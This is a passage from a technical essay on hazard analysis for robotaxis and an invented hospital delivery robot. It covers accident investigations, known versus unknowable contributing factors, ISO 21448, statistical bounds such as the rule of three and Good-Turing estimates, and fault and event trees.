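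Koopman and Widen describe several mass strandings of robotaxis. Observers attributed one to a concert whose audience overloaded the mobile phone network, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. A crowd using its phones is harmless, and one robotaxi that loses its connection and waits is usually harmless too, but a row of stopped robotaxis can block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these cases injured a person, but Koopman and Widen argue that the delays themselves were a risk.

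They also asked what would happen if an earthquake or another common cause cut the power to traffic signals. In December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco left traffic signals dark. Waymo's robotaxis sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before crossing a junction with dark signals, and they made so many requests that some cars stood waiting in the road.

Such a queue can appear without warning. In an invented example, 300 robotaxis each reach a dark signal every three minutes and ask for confirmation half of the time, which makes 50 requests a minute. Twenty remote workers who need 30 seconds for each request can answer only 40 a minute, so the number of waiting cars at first grows by ten a minute. The same staff could handle a fleet of 200 cars, which would make only 33 requests a minute.

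A company that had tested its procedure with the smaller fleet could reasonably have judged it safe. Nor would an engineer have found the problem in any single car's log, since each car acted cautiously at a junction where caution made sense. Staff numbers are usually planned from the average rate of requests, but that method fails here because a single power cut causes all the requests, so they are not independent.

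This sequence could be broken by adding staff, using cars that needed confirmation less often, or having a dispatcher keep the cars out of the dark area. Dropping the confirmation would also break it, but would remove the protection that the robotaxi in San Francisco lacked in 2023.

### Hindsight and missing records

Quinn Emanuel wrote that the San Francisco accident would never have occurred "but for a human hit-and-run driver". It also would not have occurred if the pedestrian had not crossed against the signal, or if oncoming traffic had not stopped her halfway. A but-for test identifies the events that were necessary for the harm, but it gives an investigator no basis for choosing which of them to call the cause.

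In Tempe, the NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's shortcomings, the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds this inexplicable because he thinks the NTSB correctly explained that 72 routine completions of the test route would inevitably wear down anyone's vigilance, and then blamed the operator for losing vigilance. Exponent declined to assign a single root cause to the San Francisco incident as a whole because the interactions were too complex. That choice is more useful for hazard analysis because a company can change how its own car responds to a hit-and-run driver, even though it can't eliminate such drivers.

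An incident analysis can also shift its standard of comparison. Koopman complains that Exponent's account sometimes compares the robotaxi with a superhuman machine, which could safely accelerate towards a pedestrian because it could accurately predict that she would be gone, and sometimes with a human driver, who could not have reacted in time. Each comparison may be fair by itself, but switching between them makes nearly every step look acceptable.

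Knowing the outcome of an accident also distorts judgements of what people should have foreseen. Appicharla (2024) describes two such distortions when discussing the Tempe crash in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*. Hindsight bias leads observers to exaggerate what those involved could have anticipated. Outcome bias leads them to judge a decision by its result, so that a sound decision with an unlucky outcome looks foolish. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* states that a complete safety management system at Uber would have addressed all the issues that made the testing risky. This may be true, but it is much easier to believe once investigators have listed the issues.

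The opposite mistake is to describe an event so precisely that nobody could have foreseen it. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive spoke of an extremely rare event. The Nissan threw the pedestrian over its roof into the next lane, which is rare, but it is not rare for a pedestrian to come back into a lane she has just left. Koopman suggests that she might have seen the Nissan coming and run back towards the kerb, across the robotaxi's path. An analyst who describes the scenario in these more general terms can expect to identify it before an accident happens.

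Reconstructions also depend on what the parties recorded and released. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software, and published its analysis with long passages redacted. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and some contractors who had been at the scene or connected remotely declined to talk or did not reply. Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omits General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

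Incident reports can leave out an entire sequence of events. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety agency, one day and ten days after the crash, did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. A researcher who built a database from those reports would have recorded that one car threw a pedestrian in front of another, but learned nothing about side impacts, lane edges or the risk of pulling over.

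Combinations that end harmlessly leave even less evidence. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe circuit about 50,000 times before the crash. If other operators looked down as often as the operator in the crash did, about a third of their encounters with jaywalkers would have begun with nobody watching the road. Some of those pedestrians must have walked a little faster than Herzberg or crossed a little earlier. Uber could have counted such encounters using its inward-facing cameras, but it seldom reviewed the recordings. So nobody knows whether the same conditions had occurred together on that circuit before and ended harmlessly because the pedestrian had the half second that Herzberg lacked.

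## Known, unknown and unknowable contributing factors

Uber could easily have filled some gaps in its safety analysis. Watching video for a few days would have shown how often its operators looked away while someone was crossing the road, and the operators would have mentioned the jaywalkers if asked.

The invented hospital robot shows the range of such gaps. Its analysts know that a wet floor lengthens the braking distance. They may not know, as the cleaners do, that a floor-washing machine crosses the main corridor at six every morning. Perhaps nobody knows that the machine's spray makes the robot slower to detect people, although an afternoon's trial would show it. Suppose also that, two years after the robot's launch, a textile company introduces a hospital gown whose pattern keeps the robot's software from recognising the wearer as a person. The analysts could not have tested this pattern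 before the launch because nobody had designed it yet.

The washing timetable and the spray are unknown factors, because the analysts have not identified them but could by asking around or doing more work. The gown is an unknowable factor, because no feasible analysis could have identified it at the time. It stops being unknowable once someone wears one in the corridor.

### Gomory's three categories

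The mathematician Ralph Gomory, then president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, set out the three-way distinction in a June 1995 *Scientific American* essay, "The Known, the Unknown and the Unknowable". On the *Thinking About Science* page of his website, he presents the essay's point as one about education: people learn what is known, rarely learn about what is unknown, and almost never about what is unknowable.

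Joseph Traub, a computer scientist at Columbia University, spoke in 1989 about what is unknowable in principle. He started from the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, who proved that no procedure can settle certain questions in mathematics and computing. In Edge's *The Unknown and The Unknowable*, Traub asks whether anyone could prove similar impossibility results in science. Hazard analysis needs a weaker meaning of "unknowable". For a team that has to launch a robot next spring, it should cover everything the team can't find out by then, which includes much more than what nobody could ever find out.

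Gomory believed that artificial things are simpler than natural ones and therefore easier to predict, but he made an exception for software. The blog post *The Known, the Unknown, the Unknowable* (2007) quotes his warning that as people expand and amend large programs, the programs can become complex like natural objects and behave unpredictably. An autonomous car runs such a program on public streets, and nobody designed either the program or the streets as a whole.

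Researchers in finance adopted the three categories explicitly but changed their meanings. In *The Known, the Unknown, and the Unknowable in Financial Risk Management*, Diebold, Doherty and Herring use them to criticise the habit of reducing all of a bank's risks to a single number. Roughly, Diebold (2013) calls a risk known if people know both the possible outcomes and their probabilities, unknown if they know only the outcomes, and unknowable if they know neither. By that definition, the spray in the hospital would be unknowable until someone noticed it, even though an afternoon's trial would be enough to reveal it.

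Safety engineers more often use only two categories, known and unknown. That is adequate for organising a search, but it classes both the spray and the gown as unknown, even though more searching would find the spray but not the gown. Only a design that tolerates unexpected events would help with the gown.

### Known events in unknown combinations

An analyst can know every event on a list and still not know what happens when some of them coincide. Suppose the hospital analysts have listed 30 harmless everyday conditions. These form 435 pairs, 4,060 sets of three and 27,405 sets of four. Reviewing just the sets of three, at ten minutes each, would take one analyst about 17 working weeks.

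Most combinations of normal operating conditions need no special attention. In *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) call such a combination a "corner case", for example an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the road. They reserve "edge case" for a rare situation that needs specific design work. A corner case becomes an edge case only if it is infrequent and the combination affects the system's behaviour in a new way. However, an analyst usually has to examine the combination to find out whether it has such an effect.

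Sometimes a calculation is enough, as with the robot's stopping distance, but other combinations change the meaning of the scene. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the person is resting a hand on a fixed pole, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of both arrangements for the software to treat them differently.

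Knowledge of the contributing factors may also be split among different people. In the hospital, the cleaners know when the washing machine runs, a camera engineer knows that droplets on a lens slow detection, and a dispatcher knows which robots use the corridor at six, but nobody knows how these factors combine. Bringing these people together would reveal the combination faster than filming more corridors.

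### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) summarises the aim of the 2019 edition as enlarging Area 1 (known and not hazardous) and shrinking Areas 2 (known and hazardous) and 3 (unknown and hazardous). *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* (Khatun, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same four areas in the 2022 edition. The hospital examples here assume that a person steps out 2.2 m ahead of the robot.

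| Area | Scenarios | What developers should do | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Enlarge it | A wet floor alone |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Shrink it by changing the function or restricting its use | A wet floor and slow detection |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Shrink it by finding the scenarios and then treating them as in Area 2 | A washing machine that wets the floor and sprays the camera, before anyone has noticed the spray |
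| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing to repair; scenarios move to Area 1 when someone finds them | A new floor polish that barely affects braking |

A successful search moves scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2, so the list of known hazards grows before it shrinks. A manager who judges a project by the length of that list could mistake good analysis for a product that is getting worse.

To find Area 3 scenarios, Khatun and colleagues suggest varying the parameters of known hazardous scenarios in simulation. An analyst could take the collision on a wet floor with slow detection, move the person further away step by step, and find that the robot hits anyone who steps out less than 2.7 m ahead. This works well for finding scenarios similar to known ones, but analysts would not find the spray this way unless spray were one of the parameters. The paper proposes concepts and sketches two examples,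 so it offers no evidence of how many unknown scenarios the technique would uncover.

No one knows how many unknown hazardous scenarios Area 3 contains. If engineers find 50 of them, they know that 50 fewer remain, but not whether they started with 60 or 60,000. Madala and Do accept that nobody can identify every unknown. They interpret the standards to mean that developers should mainly show that unknowns occur rarely and that they have a way to learn from those that do occur.

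### Unknown to the engineers, the vehicle or the model

Most people read ISO's areas as describing the knowledge of engineers and analysts. Madala and Do argue that the vehicle, and each learned model inside it, also has its own unknowns. A learned model is software that developers train on examples instead of programming by hand, and something is unknown to a model, in their sense, if the model fails to identify it. They also distinguish "unknown unknowns" from "unknown knowns", which are within the knowledge of a person, vehicle or model but go unrecognised when they matter.

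| | Unknown known | Unknown unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | It detects a pedestrian in one camera image and misses her in the next | It misses people in a type of clothing that was absent from its training data |
| Vehicle | Its laser scanner detects a pedestrian, but its software gives priority to the cameras, which miss her | It meets snow in a region where its developers never prepared it for snow |
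| Engineers | They know that pedestrians differ in race but assume that the model will detect everyone | They have never come across a pedestrian in a reflective costume |

The same event can fall into different categories for different parties. When a model detects a person in one image but fails to detect her in the next, the missed detection is an unknown known for the model and may be an unknown unknown for engineers who are unaware of it. Models can also respond correctly to something that no engineer considered, because they generalise from their training.

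Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had not included rain or construction zones, where people often wear it. Koopman concludes that a situation counts as an edge case if the training data under-represent it, however ordinary it looks to a person. Engineers therefore cannot predict where a vehicle will fail by listing what they find strange.

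Madala and Do support their argument with one running example and no experiment, and "knowledge" is a loose word for what a trained model has. But the distinction helps engineers choose a remedy. More training data may help with the missing clothing, whereas fixing the ignored laser scanner requires changing the rule that ranks the sensors. The distinction also explains why engineers can't simply rely on the vehicle to ask for help when it meets something new. Koopman notes that learned models tend to be over-confident in these situations.

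### Keeping doubts on record

Analysts often suspect a cause before they can confirm it, and the suspicion then gets lost. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (Leong, Kelly and Alexander, 2017) describes an imaginary meeting before a flight trial. The operators ask whether a piece of equipment will work in a certain flight profile. The project managers knew the specification was missing but never followed it up. A junior engineer worries that the pilot will have too much to do and become distracted, but he keeps quiet because he isn't sure whether this matters for safety.

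Both doubts are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More information can reduce it, unlike the randomness of a die roll. Leong and colleagues want analysts to record such doubts as "plausible-but-uncertain" causes and revisit them when they have more information.

The method begins with a checklist compiled from the literature on more than 30 safety-related topics. Its six headings are human, organisation, technology, process, information and environment. Analysts take two parts of the system, such as the ground crew and the runway, and use the headings to ask how one could affect the other. They add definite effects directly to the hazard analysis, and record those that are only plausible and track them through the system's life.

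Leong and colleagues tried this on the worked example in ARP4761, a guideline for assessing the safety of civil aircraft. In the example, a fictitious aircraft has to slow down after landing. They found three causes that were not obvious in the original: the pilot may be distracted, the aircraft may hydroplane on a wet runway so that the automatic brake does not detect the landing, and the ground crew may lack training for emergencies in bad weather.

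The hydroplaning case illustrates known events in an unknown combination. The original example already listed wet runways and the loss of automatic stopping, but as separate entries.

The ground crew's training is the plausible-but-uncertain cause, since the team cannot check it while designing the aircraft. If the team later learns that the crew follows an international runway safety programme, it can close the entry. If the team instead discovers during validation that the crew and the pilots use different emergency procedures, the entry becomes a hazard to deal with. A team that had dropped the question at the design stage might not have thought to compare the procedures.

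In the same exercise, Leong and colleagues checked ten types of system diagram from a UK Ministry of Defence framework and found that none fully represented all six headings. Most left out the environment altogether, so an analyst who uses one of these to look for combinations will not find those that involve conditions such as rain.

The approach generates many entries, and Leong and colleagues are unsure how well it scales. The aircraft example has five parts, which make ten pairs. With six headings for each part, there are 360 possible links to consider, and a system with 20 parts would have 6,840. Leong (2018), in *Managing Epistemic Uncertainties in the Underlying Models of Safety Assessment*, therefore added a procedure for deciding which doubts to pursue first. He evaluated the extended approach by combining it with existing techniques and interviewing practitioners, and found it "plausible"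 that it is feasible and systematic. That evidence concerns whether engineers could use the approach, and it remains untested whether they would miss fewer hazards with it.

### What a clean record can show

Data can also put limits on things that nobody has seen. Suppose the hospital robots run for *n* hours without a particular event. If the event occurs at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in that time is e^(−λ*n*). This chance falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 3, and at any higher rate so long a clean run would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore use the "rule of three":

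95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/*n*

By the earlier estimate, a robot meets a wet floor and slow detection together six times in a million hours. To show from observation alone that the rate is no higher than this, the robots would need to run for 3 ÷ 0.000006 hours, or 500,000 hours, without an occurrence. That would take 57 years for one robot running day and night, or 50 days for a fleet that runs 10,000 hours a day. But if the rate really is six in a million, there would be three occurrences on average in that time, and the fleet would have about a 5% chance of seeing none. Even if the true rate were only half as high, that chance would be 22%.

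Koopman, Kane and Black did the equivalent calculation for deaths on the road. Americans drove about 85 million miles per death in 2016. To be 95% sure that a driverless car matches that rate, testers would need to drive it three times as far, 255 million miles, without a death. If one death occurred during testing, the requirement would rise to 403 million miles, and with two, to 535 million.

The rule doesn't depend on a list of causes. If engineers count collisions, the bound includes collisions from combinations that nobody has thought of. However, it holds only under conditions that are hard to meet in practice:

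- The rate has to stay constant. The fleet's 500,000 hours all fall within 50 days, so they may contain no winter and no slush near the entrance.
- The events have to be independent. Koopman, Kane and Black list several that strike many vehicles at once, including storms, clock changes and Halloween costumes.
- The system has to stay the same. Strictly, any change that could affect safety sets the count back to zero, including the repair of a fault found during the test.
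- Someone has to notice the event. Recordings that nobody reviews, like most of Uber's, do not count as a clean record.

The hours also have to represent the conditions of later use, and records from human drivers can mislead. Koopman, Kane and Black imagine an automatic braking system that works badly in tight curves. If people habitually slow down for such curves, years of crash data will show no problem. The problem will appear when an autonomous car takes the curves faster.

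### How often something new turns up

The rule of three is about events that have not occurred. Analysts can also ask how much of what *has* occurred was new, using a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. Suppose the hospital has logged 2,000 disturbances to its robots and sorted them into kinds, such as "wet floor" or "bed parked in corridor". If 60 kinds appear exactly once in the log, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next disturbance will be of a new kind is:

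60 ÷ 2,000 = 3%

To see why, suppose someone has seen all but one of the 2,000 disturbances in the log. The remaining one would be new to them if it was the only one of its kind, which is true of 60 of the 2,000.

This estimate also assumes that disturbances arrive independently from a mix that doesn't change, and it depends on how staff sort them. If they split "wet floor" into spilled drinks, leaking pipes, melted snow and so on, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise, although nothing in the hospital has changed. Sorting is critical for combined events, because if staff log wet floors and slow detection as separate entries, the first time the two coincide will never be counted as something new.

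### The heavy tail

Koopman expects the rare situations on open roads to have a "heavy tail", meaning that there are a huge number of kinds, each so unlikely that it is probably missing from the training data, but that together they carry too much risk to ignore. He supports this with examples and experience but gives no fleet data on the shape of the tail.

The same estimate of 3% is compatible with both a light and a heavy tail. Suppose that in one hospital 60 kinds of disturbance remain unseen, and each accounts for one disturbance in 2,000. In a second hospital, 60,000 kinds remain unseen, and each accounts for one in two million. In both, the unseen kinds add up to 3% of all disturbances. If engineers in each hospital discover and fix 30 of the unseen kinds, the share of new disturbances falls to 1.5% in the first hospital but only to 2.9985% in the second. Koopman, Kane and Black similarly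 argue that, when problems are found and fixed on the road, removing even a large number of defects from a practically infinite pool hardly improves safety.

The Good–Turing estimate is therefore still valid when the tail is heavy, but it will fall slowly. Engineers can check whether the tail is heavy by repeating the estimate as the log grows. After 20,000 disturbances, the first hospital's log would contain almost no kinds of disturbance that had appeared exactly once, so its estimate would be close to zero. The second hospital's log would contain about 590, so its estimate would still be about 3%. A developer whose estimate stays flat has good reason to stop relying on finding and fixing problems one at a time.

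Neither statistic shows how bad the next surprise will be, because a log can cover 97% of disturbances and still miss all the fatal ones. Koopman compares rare crashes to lottery jackpots. Someone who bought a million tickets for the American Powerball lottery would learn a lot about its small prizes, but would have only about a 0.3% chance of winning the jackpot, since the odds for each ticket are one in 292 million.

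Many cars may also encounter the same surprise at once. If a new costume becomes popular at Halloween, every car in a fleet may meet it on the same evening, before engineers can respond to the first report. A fix may also fail, even when the contributing factor is known. Koopman cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 on a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

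### Claiming that all credible causes have been found

A developer eventually has to argue that the search for causes has gone far enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments at the consultancy Adelard, on behalf of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Their template for hazard analysis includes the claim that the analysis identifies all credible causes of the hazards. As evidence, they suggest minutes of review meetings, simulation results, incident reports and studies of causes and consequences.

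Bloomfield and colleagues use the word "credible" deliberately, to let analysts leave out very unusual events that are "theoretically possible but unlikely in real-life", provided they justify the omission. They also concede that completeness is hard to demonstrate in an analysis without numbers, but say developers should show that they have used all reasonable means to achieve it.

The templates list objections to their own claims, which Bloomfield and colleagues call "defeaters", along with possible answers. If causes are difficult to identify, developers can run simulations and consult experts in machine learning. If the likelihood of a learned model's failures is hard to quantify, they can assume the worst case or begin with a limited deployment. If completeness is difficult to justify, they can consult a broader range of experts and run simulations. The templates also list the objection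 that simulation tools are unreliable, which developers can answer by reviewing and benchmarking the tools or studying how they are likely to fail. Several of these answers depend on the same experts and simulations, so they all fail if the experts haven't thought of a factor, such as spray, and the simulation omits it too.

The word "credible" has no fixed scale, which causes a further problem for combined events. Analysts who judge credibility from experience with one robot or one hospital may exclude a coincidence that occurs every few weeks across the manufacturer's whole fleet. They may also judge each cause separately, find every one credible and harmless, and never consider the combination. Analysts who justify an omission should at least state how many hours of operation they had in mind.

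Minutes and study reports are evidence that a team looked for contributing factors and of how it looked, but they are weak evidence that it found them all. A claim that none remain would be easier to test if developers reported which methods they had used, how many new causes each round of analysis had produced, and how often new ones were still appearing in operation. A reviewer could then see whether discoveries were tailing off or the team had run out of time. The limited deployment that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest is perhaps their best answer to this problem, because it tests the analysis against events that the analysts did not choose.

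### A real limit or an excuse

After an accident, it can be convenient to call a contributing factor "unknowable". Koopman complains that companies too often use "edge case" to deflect embarrassing news, as though rare events did not matter for safety. The KMWorld article *Beyond the Unknown Unknowns* questions a similar defence in politics. When reporters asked former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld about secret links between governments and terrorists, he spoke of "unknown unknowns". But he knew that he lacked this information, which would make it a known unknown.

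Madala and Do count a pedestrian in a reflective costume as an unknown unknown because the engineers had never seen one. This classification is equally doubtful, since those engineers would know that cameras and laser scanners detect reflected light, and could have asked which surfaces reflect it badly or too well.

No analyst could have named the hospital gown as a cause, but analysts could have considered its effect by asking what the robot would do if its software failed to recognise a person for any reason. They might then have decided that the robot should slow down for every obstacle, recognised or not. An unknowable cause is therefore a poor excuse for omitting a protection that would also have guarded against known causes.

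This argument has a limit, because an analyst can always find a description general enough to cover an accident afterwards. "The software may fail to recognise something" covers nearly all of them, but an engineer can't use it to estimate how often the failure will happen or to design a test for it. General protections also have drawbacks. A robot that stopped for every unidentified shape would deliver very little, and its stops could block a corridor in an emergency. If analysts had to answer for everything that a general phrase could have covered, no analysis would count as competent.

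The number of combinations also limits what hazard analysis can find. Koopman thinks developers will probably not solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future, because the world keeps changing and rare events may be too numerous to catch. STPA and other methods are meant to uncover some unknown unknowns, but no method can examine every case in a practically infinite set. Koopman therefore asks whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He believes robotaxis have not reached that point and could easily need another decade, if they ever reach it.

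Investigators should judge whether a factor was knowable from the information available before the accident, because hindsight makes almost any factor look knowable. They can ask whether an employee had raised the issue, what it would have cost to investigate, and whether new kinds of disturbance were still appearing at a steady rate when the company launched. If that rate was steady at 3%, the company had good reason to expect another new kind of disturbance, even though it could not have known which kind.

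The records that Leong and colleagues recommend would help to answer these questions, and they could count for or against the company. A tracked doubt might show that the team had investigated a cause as far as it reasonably could, or that it had suspected the cause and launched anyway. The junior engineer in the imaginary meeting kept quiet only because he was inexperienced, but if investigators use such records mainly to assign blame, experienced engineers will have a reason to keep quiet too.

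## Event trees and fault trees: writing combinations as logic

Once the hospital's cleaners, camera engineer and dispatcher have pooled what they know, someone still has to write down which combinations of events end in a collision. Engineers have two standard diagrams for this. An event tree works forward from an initiating event to its possible outcomes, while a fault tree works backward from a harm to the events that could cause it. Analysts therefore have to choose a particular accident before they draw a fault tree, but not before they draw an event tree.

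### Forward from a person in the corridor

Suppose a person steps out 2.2 m ahead of the delivery robot. The analyst asks in turn whether the floor is wet, whether detection is slow, and whether the robot is travelling at its higher speed. Each question splits every branch in two, so the tree has eight endings. The robot hits the person in the four endings where at least two conditions hold, and stops in time in the other four.

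Each branch also needs a probability. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), each event's probability must account for all the events before it in the sequence. For the robot, the analyst needs to know how often detection is slow on a wet floor and how often it is slow on a dry one. An analyst who uses the same figure for both branches assumes that wet floors and slow detection are unrelated.

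Event trees grow quickly. According to NASA, a full risk assessment of the Space Shuttle can contain tens of thousands of accident sequences. Analysts therefore often keep the questions in an event tree broad, such as "does the cooling system work?", and draw a fault tree to find the probability of each complicated answer.

### Backward from the collision

Engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey of more than 150 papers. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues wrote the classic textbook, *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and NASA later updated it for aerospace.

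The harm is the tree's "top event". The analyst works out its immediate causes, then the causes of those, and stops at "basic events" that need no further explanation. Gates show how the events at one level produce the event above them.

| Gate | The event above it occurs when | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All the events below occur | A person appears, and the robot needs more than 2.2 m to stop |
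| OR | At least one event below occurs | The floor is wet from a spilled drink or from the washing machine |
| Combination | At least a stated number of the events below occur | Two of wet floor, slow detection and higher speed |
| Inhibit | The event below occurs while an enabling condition holds | A camera's weakness in dim light slows detection only if the corridor is dim |
| Priority AND | All the events below occur in a stated order | The robot speeds up and then reaches a wet patch |

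NASA advises analysts to take one small step at a time. The immediate cause of the collision is that a person appears and the robot cannot stop within 2.2 m. An analyst who jumps straight from the collision to wet floors may forget that brake failure could also keep the robot from stopping. If we assume that the brakes and software work as designed, the tree is short:

- The robot hits a person (AND)
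  - A person appears 2.2 m ahead
  - The robot needs more than 2.2 m to stop (at least two of three)
    - Wet floor
    - Slow detection
    - Higher speed

None of these basic events is a breakdown, but a fault tree can still include them because NASA uses "fault" more broadly than "failure". If a drawbridge opens because its operator gave the command at the wrong moment, the bridge has not failed, but its opening is still a fault. The handbook also has a separate symbol for events expected in normal operation. However, an analyst who takes the name "fault tree" literally could easily leave out an ordinary event such as a person walking down a corridor.

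The tree has three minimal cut sets, each consisting of the person's appearance and one pair of conditions. The set of all four events is not minimal, because the collision would still happen without any one of the three conditions. In larger trees, analysts look first for cut sets with a single event, since nothing else has to go wrong. NASA also recommends looking for sets with similar members, such as several identical valves, because one manufacturing defect could disable them all. Looking for similarity would not help in the hospital, because the wet floor and the slow camera are linked only by the washing machine.

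### The robot's tree in numbers

Suppose a person appears in 1 trip in 1,000, and each of the three conditions holds on 5% of trips. These shares are higher than the earlier rates would give, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. If everything is independent, the probability of a collision on a given trip is:

0.001 × (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³) = 0.00000725

That is 7.25 collisions in a million trips. The first term in the brackets covers trips on which exactly two conditions hold, and the second covers trips with all three. Analysts often approximate this by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets, which gives 3 × 0.05² × 0.001, or 7.5 in a million. The sum counts trips with all three conditions three times, but the error is small when the events are rare.

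Now suppose the washing machine makes detection slow on half of the trips with a wet floor, while slow detection still occurs on 5% of trips overall. The higher speed remains independent of both. Wet floor and slow detection then coincide on 2.5% of trips instead of 0.25%. Exactly one of the two occurs on another 5% of trips, and the robot is also going faster on a twentieth of those, which adds 0.25% of all trips. The total is 2.75% of trips, or 27.5 collisions per million trips after accounting for how rarely a person appears.

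| Conditions when the person appears | Impact speed | Collisions per million trips, all independent | Collisions per million trips, with the washing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet floor and slow detection only | 0.87 m/s | 2.375 | 23.75 |
| Higher speed and slow detection only | 1.48 m/s | 2.375 | 1.25 |
| Wet floor and higher speed only | 1.26 m/s | 2.375 | 1.25 |
| All three | 1.76 m/s | 0.125 | 1.25 |
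| **Total** | | **7.25** | **27.5** |

The fault tree and the shares for each condition are the same in both cases, but collisions are almost four times as frequent with the washing machine. The hardest impacts, which occur when all three conditions are present, are ten times as frequent. The event tree shows this because it keeps the four collision paths separate, whereas the fault tree merges them into one top event.

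The link between water and detection also changes which remedy is worth choosing. NASA suggests measuring an event's importance by how much preventing it would lower the probability of the top event. When the conditions are independent, preventing any one of them lowers that probability from 7.25 to 2.5 in a million. With the washing machine, preventing slow detection lowers it from 27.5 to 2.5 in a million, but banning the higher speed lowers it only to 25.

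### Adding weather, light and traffic

Fault trees traditionally traced accidents to faulty components, which is of little help when no component failed. In *Identification and Quantification of Hazardous Scenarios for Automated Driving* (2020), Kramer, Neurohr and colleagues extended the method to include conditions outside the vehicle. They developed it with German carmakers and suppliers in PEGASUS, a research project on testing automated driving. Their test case was the project's Highway Chauffeur, a conceptual system for driving on German motorways at up to 130 km/h.

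The analysts start with the system's operating conditions and a model of the information each component passes to the next. After listing the ways the car could misbehave, they draw an "environment fault tree" for each hazard. They work back from the hazard through the components to the sensors, looking for weaknesses in the design or specification. They then use inhibit gates to record which surroundings expose each weakness. In the street example, the gate would let the camera's weakness in glare contribute to the hazard only when the sun is low.

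Next, the analysts reduce the tree to its environmental conditions, check these for common causes and put them in chronological order. This gives engineers a scenario to test. In one example, a car drives in fog, which impairs its lidar, and enters a tunnel, where poor light impairs its cameras. A much slower car then moves in from the left, outside the view of the front radar. Drivers routinely deal with fog, tunnels and slow cars, but here each one causes a problem for a different sensor.

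To estimate how often a hazard occurs, Kramer and colleagues give every condition an exposure *e*, the probability of meeting it, and an error rate *μ*, the probability that it then causes an error that spreads through the system. They multiply these for all the conditions in a minimal cut set, add up the cut sets and multiply by the probability of the basic scenario:

P(hazard in scenario) ≤ P(scenario) × Σ (product of all *μe* in each cut set)

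If analysts do not know an error rate, they set it to 1, the worst case. For the hospital robot, with a person's appearance as the scenario, this gives 7.5 collisions per million trips.

Engineers can also start from an allowed collision rate and calculate the error rates it permits. If a regulator allowed at most one collision in a million trips, and engineers divided that allowance equally among the three pairs, the product of the error rates in each pair could be at most about 0.13. The robot would then have to avoid a collision in about 87% of its encounters with any pair.

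But the formula gives a true upper limit only if the conditions are independent or tend not to occur together. With the washing machine, the robot has 27.5 collisions in a million trips, above the supposed maximum of 7.5. Setting the error rates to 1 does not prevent this, because the mistake is in multiplying the exposures. The reliability of the calculation therefore depends on the earlier check for common causes.

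Kramer and colleagues report that the Highway Chauffeur exercise showed the method was usable in practice. They leave open how well it finds hazards compared with other methods such as STPA, and expect that only later evidence, such as hazard rates in real traffic, can settle this.

### Errors that matter only in sequence

A learned object detector may miss a vehicle in one camera frame and find it in the next. One miss is harmless, but a long run of misses is hazardous, as the repeated changes of label were in Tempe. A basic event called "detector misses vehicle" would not distinguish these cases. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) instead puts patterns of errors over time into the tree. STEAM is the paper's model of such errors, and MoSAFE is its method for finding which patterns are dangerous.

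The method requires a model of the car's motion and driving rules, and a more detailed model of its components. In the main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 m ahead. It should brake gently for 15 seconds and stop 5 m short. Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide the approach into 150 steps of a tenth of a second and interrupt the braking in some of them. If they interrupt it in fewer than 19 steps, the car can compensate by braking harder later, wherever the interruptions fall. A crash in the most severe injury class requires interruptions in at least 36 steps.

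The timing of interruptions matters as well as their total length. In one run, two interruptions totaling 4 seconds led to a collision at 6 m/s, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment could do the same. The limit of 19 steps is deliberately conservative, so some patterns above it are also safe.

The analysts then work backward through the components. The car fails to brake when its tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, reports nothing ahead. The tracker keeps a vehicle on record through short gaps in detection, so it can reduce the number of missed frames but never increase it. Fewer than 19 missed frames from the detector therefore cannot cause a crash either. The tree's basic event becomes "19 or more missed frames out of 150", and engineers can test the detector to estimate how often that happens.

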